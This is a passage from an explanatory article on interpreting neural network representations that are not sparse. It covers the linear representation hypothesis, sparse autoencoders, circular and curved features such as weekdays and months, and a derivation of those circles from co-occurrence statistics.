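# Interpreting neural networks whose representations are not sparse

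## What does it mean for a representation to be sparse, dense or distributed?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. In a language model, the list for one token (a word or a piece of one) at one layer is called an activation. We can think of an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these points to work out what a network has computed. Most of their tools are based on the assumption that each concept has its own direction in the space, and that any one input uses only a few of these directions. Representations that fit this description are sparse. The assumption has been useful, but researchers have also found concepts that lie on circles and curves, and signals that appear on almost every token.

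### Activations, features and directions

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) treats the stream as a sequence of spaces, one per layer, all with the same number of dimensions.

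A feature is a property of the input, or a variable the model computes, that its activations encode. The definition is loose, and tightening it has proved hard: Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and held only lightly to the one they used. Their account of how features sit in activation space had more influence. Each feature has a direction W, and if several features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the activation is the sum

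a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + …

In an example from Mackey and colleagues, the activation for "Paris" might contain some of the "France" direction and some of the "capital cities" direction, but none of the "baseball" direction. The best-known evidence for such directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

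Probing and steering are two common tools that build on this picture. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from activations, and a linear probe predicts it from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Steering means changing an activation while the network runs to change what the network does. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example of a typical steering vector, the average activation over several true statements minus the average over similar false ones.

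A concept's probe and its steering vector are different objects, though people often call both "the direction" for the concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. A probe that reads "cat" without picking up any "happy" must be at right angles to the "happy" direction, so it cannot point along the "cat" direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the two objects also respond differently to a change of scale. If every activation doubled in length, a steering vector would have to double too, while a probe's weights would have to halve.

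### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to represent far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in networks small enough to check. They took vectors v of artificial features, compressed each into a narrower layer (h = Wv), and trained the network to rebuild the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features, two dimensions and features that were always on, the network kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly zero, it also stored extra ones at overlapping angles. An active feature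 then adds small false values to the outputs for the features it overlaps with. This does little harm when features are rare, because they seldom occur together and the ReLU filters out small errors. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the resulting assumption as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to recover the list. That is the job of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In the version that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, set out, an encoder turns the activation x into a long vector of non-negative entries, z = ReLU(xW). A dictionary D holds one direction per entry, and zD is the rebuilt activation. Training chooses W and D to minimise

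‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the number or size of the active entries in z, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. So the objective favours descriptions that use few entries on each input, whether or not the network's own computation uses the same units.

### Distributed codes before deep learning

The vocabulary is older than these tools and causes some trouble. Neuroscientists long debated whether single cells or whole populations carry information, and connectionists, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units, took up the idea of a distributed representation. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) revisits an example from Thorpe (1989). Suppose a set of neurons, each either on or off, must represent four shapes in four colours. A local code gives each of the sixteen coloured shapes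 its own neuron. Another code uses four neurons for colour and four for shape, so a red triangle switches on two neurons. A third uses only four neurons and gives each coloured shape its own arbitrary on-off pattern, as a computer would.

Both of the smaller codes count as "distributed", but Olah argues that they have little else in common. The eight-neuron code composes independent features. The four-neuron code superposes unrelated items, and a later neuron generally cannot pick out "red" by taking a weighted sum of the code's neurons. The two strategies compete because features that combine freely leave no unused patterns for storing anything else. Superposition in a language model is a compromise in which features combine, but only a few at a time.

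"Dense" also has two meanings. Neuroscientists call the four-neuron code dense because every neuron takes part in representing every item. In interpretability, a dense feature is active on a large share of inputs. A residual-stream vector can have thousands of non-zero entries and still be the sum of a few rarely active features, so whether a representation is sparse depends on whether one counts entries or features.

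The SAE descends from sparse coding. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces sparse coding to Olshausen and Field, who proposed in the 1990s that natural signals are combinations of a few patterns from a large set. Neuroscientists mostly used the idea to explain how neurons respond to a stimulus. Elhage and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers work in the opposite direction, looking for sparse features that underlie the neurons' activity.

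Neuroscience also supplied the idea of a population code, in which the population matters more than any direction. A tuning curve plots one neuron's response against the value of a stimulus, such as the direction an animal's head is facing. Each neuron responds to a range of values, the ranges overlap, and the activity of the whole population identifies the value. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) describes work that recovered a ring from the joint activity of the mammalian head-direction system. One number, the heading, locates a point on the ring, so the ring's intrinsic dimension is one. Its embedding dimension, the number of dimensions the ring spans, is at least two. Intrinsic and embedding dimension also describe a feature manifold, which is a curve or surface in a network's activation space along which the value of one concept varies smoothly.

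### The strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues wrote that features correspond to directions but did not settle whether they meant every feature. Smith (2024) separated the two readings in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The strong linear representation hypothesis holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions in its activation space, and the weak one holds that some are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. He thought that some people do hold the strong form, and he argued that some safety strategies imply it even if the researchers pursuing them would not endorse it. For example, a plan to find all of a model's features by looking for directions, then check whether each is safe, would miss any feature that is not a direction.

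Both forms of the linear representation hypothesis are awkward to test. One good counterexample is enough to refute the strong form as Smith stated it, but not the version in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which covers "all or the vast majority" of features. The weak form is even harder to test because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some" features it covers, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and a large share of those they classified simply assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool.

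They would require every claim of linearity to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The dataset matters because GloVe, a set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the problems in one collection of "king is to queen" analogies and under 30% in a larger one. The layer matters because the best-known theoretical arguments for linearity cover only a model's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for traits such as sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The model matters because a result for one model may not hold for a successor with different training data.

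A small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature can matter. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, one of the hypothesis's main proponents, suggested that the model might be using other features. Neel Nanda then found that probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. This was a success for the hypothesis, because it had made a risky prediction that came true. But the case also shows that the hypothesis is hard to refute, because when a probe fails, one can always propose that the feature was the wrong one.

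Lee and colleagues distinguish between representing a feature linearly and using that representation, which researchers often conflate. A model represents a feature linearly, at a given layer and over a given dataset, if some matrix W and offset b exist such that Wx + b predicts the feature's value with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if intervening on it changes the output in the corresponding way. A probe can only support the claim that the model represents the feature linearly.

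The formation test is more permissive than it may appear. If the seven days of the week are spaced equally round a circle, a linear classifier with one weight vector pointing at each day will classify every day correctly, even though the days share a single plane and none has a direction independent of the others. A linear probe for "red" would also succeed on Olah's local code, by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, although nothing in that code represents red as such. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the shape of a representation.

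### Four ways the sparse picture can fail

"One feature, one rarely used direction" bundles several assumptions, and each can fail without the others.

A feature may need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns d numbers to each input in some subset of all inputs, and calls the feature active on that subset. Many such functions only combine simpler ones. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place name split into two independent numbers, and a dog breed feature with one direction per breed splits into parts that never occur together. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in either of these ways. Real data seldom fits or violates this definition exactly, so in practice Engels and colleagues search over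 rotations and measure how much information the resulting coordinates still share.

Engels and colleagues cite an example in which a transformer, trained on sequences from a simple random process, represented the probability of each next token in a fractal pattern. Suppose there are three possible tokens. Their probabilities sum to one, so every combination lies in a flat triangle, and two numbers locate a point in it. If the points fill the triangle, no rotation makes those two numbers independent, because independent coordinates would fill a rectangle. The feature is therefore two-dimensional, even though it isn't curved.

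A representation can be curved even when the concept is a single number. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a small model to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives in a valley. The car's position is one number, but the vectors for images of the car at different positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly along the slope. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the predicted frame became garbled partway, or the car jumped to an unrelated position where the line crossed the curve again. Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, so it is unsuitable here.

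A representation may also have no privileged set of directions. This is harmless if directions other than the coordinate axes still have meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying a random invertible transformation to a model's word embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. The individual coordinates of an embedding therefore have no special meaning, but a gender direction survives the change and can still be found. Interpretation is harder when no other directions stand out either. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives an example with a linear autoencoder. Rotating its dictionary, which replaces W with WQ, leaves the reconstruction of every input unchanged because WQ(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ. In two dimensions, a signal that was entirely in the first coordinate is now spread over both,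 and reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the two descriptions.

An SAE's sparsity penalty breaks such ties. According to Yao and colleagues, a penalty on individual entries rules out every way of mixing them except reordering them and flipping their signs. This gives a definite answer, but the answer may reflect the penalty more than the network. We don't know how often this happens in practice, and some evidence suggests that real models are less symmetrical than the argument assumes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that in every trained model tested, simple readouts of linguistic and perceptual features relied on fewer units in the model's native coordinates than in random rotations of them. The difference was small before training and grew during training.

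Finally, a feature may be dense, meaning that it is active most of the time. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, adds a learned position vector to the representation of every token, so the position signal is always present. Engels and colleagues note that these vectors trace a helix, but the signal would be just as dense if they lay along a straight line. Density reduces the benefit of superposition, because a feature that is always active interferes with its neighbours on every input. An SAE also incurs a penalty for such a feature every time.

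### Curved features that are rarely active

A feature can be sparse even if it is not a single direction. For example, a circle representing the days of the week takes up two dimensions, but it is inactive on the great majority of tokens because they have nothing to do with weekdays. Most of the published evidence is about the dimension and curvature of features, not their sparsity.

Bhalla and colleagues write this down as an additive mixture of manifolds. An activation is

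x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over a small set S of active manifolds

Each mᵢ is a point on manifold i, such as Tuesday on the weekday circle, and fᵢ places that point in activation space. Only a few of the manifolds contribute to any one activation, just as only a few directions do in the original picture. If manifold i is a ray (a half-line from the origin), then fᵢ(mᵢ) is a fixed direction scaled by some amount. If all the manifolds are rays, the formula reduces to the usual linear representation hypothesis. Superposition carries over too, and occurs when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the dimension of the activation space. A circle adds two dimensions to this total, while a direction adds one.

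Bhalla and colleagues adopt the model to prove things about SAEs and do not claim that networks follow it. They call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope, because researchers observe clouds of points that seem to lie near a curve. Mackey and colleagues use a very similar formula, in which some terms are straight and others curved, and call it the "weak linear representation hypothesis". It differs from Smith's weak form of the hypothesis because it specifies what the features that are not directions look like and how they combine.

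Whether a curved feature contradicts the hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues' work prompted Olah to return to the question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where he conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linear behavior means that the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations, and that making a feature more intense scales its representation up. Olah thinks the second claim matters far more. If some features turn out to be multidimensional, researchers can adapt most interpretability work with little change, but if features do not add and scale, basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights are open again.

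A multidimensional feature can satisfy both conditions, though scaling restricts its shape. After allowing for any constant offset, every point on the manifold has to lie on a ray from zero, and moving outward along the ray has to mean more of the same thing, so only a change of angle can change the meaning. The weekday circle fits this well, because the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives how strongly the day is present. Each ray acts as a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, which explains why probes and steering vectors can work on the circle for a single day, such as Tuesday. But there are infinitely many rays and none is privileged, so a list of them is a poor description of the whole feature.

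Some features may fail even this looser test. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes "value-coding" features, in which the amount along a direction is itself a coordinate or the value of a sine. Doubling that amount changes which value is represented, not how strongly the feature is present.

Olah also asked how a true multidimensional feature differs from a set of ordinary features that tend to occur together, and tentatively suggested continuity. Seven separate weekday directions could happen to lie in a ring, but if the model also places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the ring is more likely to be a single multidimensional feature.

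## Which concepts have been found on circles, curves and other shapes?

The weekday circle is the best known of these shapes, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly than most. They have since reported spirals, spheres and a colour wheel, usually after choosing a concept with a known structure and checking whether a model reproduces it. The hardest case for the linear representation hypothesis comes from small recurrent networks that store the order of a sequence in the sizes of vectors rather than on a curve.

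### Weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues searched for multidimensional features without choosing the concepts first. They reasoned that an SAE could reconstruct the weekday circle from two directions, but both would have to be active on nearly every weekday token, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE should instead learn many directions spread around the circle, each at a small angle to its neighbours. Grouping the SAE's directions by angle should therefore put each circle in its own cluster.

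Researchers sorted about 25,000 sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results along their principal components, the perpendicular axes on which the points vary most. Of the roughly 500 clusters they inspected, three showed clear circles: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. A similar search of layer 8 of Mistral 7B produced about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found days and months again, but no other clear case.

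They also turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores for a cloud of points in a plane. The separability index is

S = min I(a; b), over all rotations of the plane

where a and b are the two coordinates and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. If some rotation makes the coordinates independent, S is zero. The weekday cloud scored 0.95 bits. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside one thin band across the plane, and a high value suggests several features that take turns. The weekday cloud scored 0.48, against 0.18 for an artificial feature built to be irreducible, so the weekdays fit the definition only loosely. On a ranking that combined both scores, weekdays came 9th of the 1,000 clusters, years 15th and months 28th. Engels and colleagues were unsure whether they had failed to interpret some of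 the other high scorers.

Neither score depends on which point is which day, so seven clumps arranged round a ring in a random order would score just as well. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the order is the real finding. If we ignore rotations and reflections, seven items can sit round a ring in 360 orders and twelve items in about 20 million, so the months are very unlikely to be in calendar order by chance.

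However, the order of the points doesn't show how many dimensions a feature has. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives a rival explanation in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features produces a similar circle, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats the question as open. Olah suggested continuity as the mark of a true multidimensional feature, and Engels and colleagues have some evidence of it. In Mistral, "winter" falls between December and January, and "very late on Monday" falls on Tuesday's side of Monday. But a token that activated separate December and January directions would also fall between them.

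To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues tested them on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it solved only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would.

In the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the weekday token's activation to the point

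(cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

where α numbers the days from 0 to 6. They then moved the activation to a different day's point and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the token's entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the angle determined which day the model treated as the starting point. The plane from the SAE clusters worked nearly as well at layer 8, and it transferred better. At layer 6 it still changed the answer, while a map fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

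So two coordinates are enough to specify which day these models start from. The experiment doesn't show how they do the addition, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts.

### Storing order as magnitude

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) reads a sequence one token at a time and stores all its memory of the sequence in one vector, the hidden state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30 and then repeat them in order. The hidden states had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions, and GRUs of every size repeated at least 95% of test sequences perfectly.

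The natural linear solution is to give each position in the sequence its own subspace. To look for these subspaces, Csordás and colleagues learned a rotation of the hidden state. They then used interchange interventions, which copy the coordinates for chosen positions from one sequence's hidden state into another's. If the subspaces are real, the network should repeat the second sequence with only those tokens changed. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a third scheme based on scale. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the intended sequence.

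| What the intervention assumes | 48 dims | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the smallest networks only the scale-based scheme worked. A toy version that Csordás and colleagues built shows the idea. Each token has one vector, whatever its position, and the hidden state after reading a sequence is

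h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + …

The first token dominates the hidden state because the later tokens combined cannot outweigh it. The network outputs that token, takes it back as input and subtracts it from the hidden state, which leaves the second token dominant. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network must peel off each layer to reach the next.

This is a stronger counterexample than the weekday circle. The circle lies in a plane, and a weighted sum of the activation's entries can pick out any one day. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. No weighted sum can do the same for the onion. For example, when the toy model is given two tokens, each either A or B, the strength of the B direction is 1.4 if both tokens are B, 1 if only the first is, 0.4 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. As the strength falls, the answer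 to "Is the second token B?" goes yes, no, yes, no, so no threshold can separate the two answers. The A direction doesn't help, because the two strengths always add up to 1.4.

Probe results from the trained networks fit this explanation. At 64 dimensions, a linear probe scored 1%, a small nonlinear network scored 4%, and a probe designed to peel off the layers scored 97%. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that did not read their own outputs back in and so could not peel off layers. A linear probe scored 89% on those of the same size, so linear probes do not fail on GRUs in general. In Olah's terms, onion representations are still additive but fail the scaling condition, because making a token's vector longer changes the token's position in the sequence rather than how strongly it is present.

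The result is narrow, because the onion appeared only in the smallest networks, which had to store nearly 300 combinations of token and position in a few dozen dimensions. Networks with more room used subspaces. The onion also works only for reading a sequence out in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that something similar could arise in transformers, which fit an enormous number of features into a limited residual stream, but they did not test this. The last column of the table shows that the scale-based intervention also succeeded 94% of the time in networks that demonstrably had a subspace for each position. Its success alone therefore does not identify which representation a network uses, and the case for the onion depends on the linear alternatives having failed.

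### Scoring rival shapes for one concept

A plot that looks circular might fit some other shape better. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, made the comparison explicit. Their method starts with a label for each activation, such as a date, and a formula for how far apart two labels should be if the proposed shape is right. For a circle, with dates expressed as fractions of a year and δ the difference between two of them, the distance is

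d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

This puts 31 December next to 1 January, while a line would put them at opposite ends. The method then finds a linear projection W, usually into three dimensions, that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. The score is the mismatch that remains on activations held back from the fitting, called the stress:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

where both sums run over pairs of activations and lower is better. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven candidates: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of equidistant clusters.

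Tiblias and colleagues used prompts that described three people doing something at different times and asked a question about them. They ran their main comparison on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to three billion parameters, and repeated it on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Calendar dates fitted a circle best in nearly every model. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, so the step from days to weeks was about as long as the step from months to years. However, the labels in the test data were also spaced logarithmically, and they warn that this may have produced the effect.

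The best shape also changed with the question. When the question was who had acted first, the dates stayed on a circle in the activation at the prompt's last token, even though a line is enough to find the earliest date in a calendar year. When the question was who was born in spring, the same dates formed clusters.

The best shape often won by a small margin, so Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated resampling to establish a clear winner for each task. They suggest that a model may hold several valid geometries for one concept. The projection may also create some of the ambiguity, because a curve that bends through many dimensions can look circular in one projection and semicircular in another. Shuffling the labels made the stress much worse, so the fit is not arbitrary. But the method can only rank shapes that the user supplies, and it would not find an onion representation because the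 projection W is linear.

Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the subspaces they had found in the first layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the information in these subspaces, but weaker evidence about its shape, because noise disrupts a line as readily as a circle.

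### The periodic table and other known structures

Atomic number increases steadily through the periodic table, while chemical properties recur from one row to the next. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for a spiral that combined these two patterns in Llama 3.1 70B. They assigned coordinates to the first 50 elements, with atomic number as the height and the element's column in the table as the angle, and fitted a linear map between activations and these coordinates. They then used the map to construct an activation for an element without using that element's own activation, inserted it at layer 20, and asked the model for the atomic number.

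With two versions of the spiral, 70% and 72% of the answers were within 2 of the correct number, compared with 38% for a straight line and 48% for a grid with as many dimensions as the spiral. Shuffling the angles reduced the simpler spiral's score from 70% to 20%. But the line's answers had a higher overall correlation with the true atomic numbers than the spiral's, 0.96 against 0.88. And when Lei and Cooper applied spiral coordinates to prompts about the plain numbers 1 to 50 rather than elements, 48% of the answers still fell within 2. The spiral seems to help the model get close to the right element, but the evidence that the model itself uses a spiral is weaker than the evidence that it uses a circle for weekdays.

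*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) compared models' activations with human judgements of similarity. Llama 3 8B arranged colours, which the prompts gave only as hexadecimal codes, in a ring much like the human colour wheel. Musical pitches formed an arc in Qwen 3 4B. Both shapes were clearest in intermediate layers and faded in later ones. Singh and Chopra did not intervene on the models, so their results don't show whether the models use these shapes. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found a helix for numbers in GPT-J, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found a rippling curve for the number of characters in a line of text.

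### How common are these shapes?

The list of linear features is longer than the list of features found on circles, curves and other shapes. Lee and colleagues count eleven papers with examples of linear representation and six with counterexamples. The linear features include sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy, political leaning, grammatical number and the relation between a country and its capital. The counterexamples are mostly quantities with many ordered values, such as months, numbers and positions in a sequence.

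These counts are weak evidence of how common each kind is. Many of the linear results come from contrasts between two groups, such as true and false statements. The averages of two groups always lie on a line, so such an experiment could not have revealed a curve. Some concepts have also been reported as both linear and curved. Lee and colleagues list the latitude and longitude of places as linear in Llama 2 and Pythia, while Tiblias and colleagues found that a sphere fitted cities better than any of the alternatives they tried. Both can be right, because height on a sphere rises steadily with latitude, so a linear probe can use it to predict latitude. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that linear probes read numeric magnitude accurately in all three models it covers, even though the representation needed four or five principal components.

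The studies that found curves have the opposite bias. Tiblias and colleagues, Lei and Cooper, and Singh and Chopra began with a concept whose structure they already knew. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models, but they too chose their concepts in advance. Apollo Research describes a streetlight effect, in which people found circles because circles are easy to see in two dimensions and earlier work on modular arithmetic had prepared people to look for them. It concludes that much more such structure probably remains undiscovered. That may be right, but Engels and colleagues looked through some 2,500 clusters in two models and recognised only a handful of circles. They could not tell whether multidimensional features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering had missed them.

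The broadest unsupervised count so far comes from Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. They trained autoencoders in which a single dictionary entry can cover several dimensions, and examined layer 18 of a small Qwen 3.5 model. Five dimensions captured most entries well. Much of the structure was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. Many of the shapes they describe are not smooth curves. For example, one entry responds to references to the United States and contains separate clumps for the individual tokens of "U.S." The count also depends on their choice to let each entry combine only a few directions. When they removed that limit, most entries spread over a large number of dimensions. They have not yet tested whether removing any of these entries changes the model's behaviour.

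## Why do networks form circles and curves?

Different organisations trained GPT-2, Mistral and Llama, yet all three place the months in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to a regularity in the training text: how often two months appear near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

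### From word counts to a circle

The proof concerns word embeddings, where the route from data to vectors is simple enough to follow exactly. Algorithms such as word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words appear within a few words of each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear together. Their normalised co-occurrence is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

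A word pair's entry in M is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, positive if they appear together more often, and negative if less often. Training adjusts the word vectors until the inner product of each pair (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) is as close as possible to the pair's entry in M.

With d dimensions, the best solution uses the eigenvectors of M with the d largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each axis of the embedding space corresponds to one eigenvector, and a word's coordinate on that axis is its number in the list times the square root of the eigenvalue. If there are enough dimensions to reproduce M in full, the arrangement of the months depends only on the 12 × 12 block of M for the months.

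Suppose that each entry in this block depends only on the interval between the two months, so that January and February score the same as November and December. Each row is then a copy of the row above, shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To check this, write C(a) for the co-occurrence of months separated by a, and apply the matrix to the wave e^(ikx), where x is a month's position in the year:

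Σⱼ C(xⱼ − xᵢ) e^(ikxⱼ) = [Σₐ C(a) e^(ika)] e^(ikxᵢ)

The bracket is the same for every month, so the matrix has only rescaled the wave. Two months forward counts the same as two months back, so the waves for k and −k have equal eigenvalues and combine into a cosine and a sine. Apart from a constant factor, the coordinates of a month are therefore

√λ₁ cos k₁x, √λ₁ sin k₁x, √λ₂ cos k₂x, √λ₂ sin k₂x, …

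The first pair completes one cycle a year and traces a circle. The second pair completes two cycles a year and the third completes three, and these harmonics add ripples to the circle.

The size of the ripples depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with the interval. In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that it falls roughly exponentially, as e^(−|Δx|/σ). They scale the year to run from −1 to 1, which makes kₙ = πn, and for many evenly spaced points the squared amplitude of harmonic n is

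aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

If σ = 1, the association between two months shrinks by a factor of e over half a year. Then a₁² is 0.184 and a₂² is 0.049, so the second harmonic has 52% of the amplitude of the first. This ratio never drops below half, however slowly the association decays. The usual two-dimensional plot of the months therefore omits much of the variance. At σ = 1, the flat circle captures only about 60% of it, and adding a third axis bends the circle into a saddle.

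Years do not wrap around, so their matrix is not circulant. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer come in equal pairs. Sines and cosines alternate, each with its own frequency and a smaller amplitude than the one before. Plotting any two against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by two oscillations at different frequencies, and the top two give an open arc. Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars caused by the large number of articles about them.

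The same mathematics explains how several concepts in the previous section could be both curved and linearly readable. A linear probe should read position well from a rippled curve because it can add up the available waves to approximate a straight line. This sum is a truncated Fourier series. For evenly spaced values on a loop, the formulas in the proof imply that a probe on the first circle alone can recover 61% of the variance in position, and that a probe on three sine–cosine pairs can recover 83%.

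The theory does not fit real data perfectly. Its simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about half are negative, so the theory usually predicts the relative sizes of the harmonics correctly but not their absolute scale. "May" is out of place because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the axes for the word embeddings. "May" on its own was also out of place in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, but in the prompt "The month of the year is May" it moved back towards the circle over successive layers. Word embeddings can't use context in this way, so the proof does not cover everything a language model does with months. The theory predicts the shapes in Gemma well, but the evidence that it applies there is this resemblance rather than a proof.

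### Removing the months' own statistics

The circle of months does not come only from months appearing near other months. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M to zero, as if months appeared near each other only as often as expected by chance, and recomputed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their inner products were close to the original values of the deleted entries.

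The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year that a passage is about. Word i has its own season tᵢ, and its probability is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g peaks at zero and falls away on both sides. Averaging over the year gives P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)), where K depends only on the gap between the two seasons. So the whole seasonal vocabulary shares the symmetry that the first argument assumed for the months. With N seasonal words, the largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, but the deleted block never has more than 144 entries. When N is large, the deletion hardly disturbs the leading eigenvectors. Compression matters here, because in the idealised theory an embedding with as many dimensions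 as words would reproduce the zeros exactly and lose the circle.

A smaller experiment supports this explanation. With the month–month entries still at zero, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in a circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. As the researchers increased the number of helper words, the error fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones. This is better evidence than a plot that matches the prediction, because the experiment changes the supposed cause and includes a control. However, it used word embeddings, not a language model retrained on altered text.

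The derivation does not depend on whether the months are a single circular feature or twelve correlated ones, a question left open earlier. It starts from a table of similarities and produces a circle in either case. It also does not account for how often a feature is active, so it explains why a representation is curved but not why one would be dense.

### Chords, stars and other symmetries

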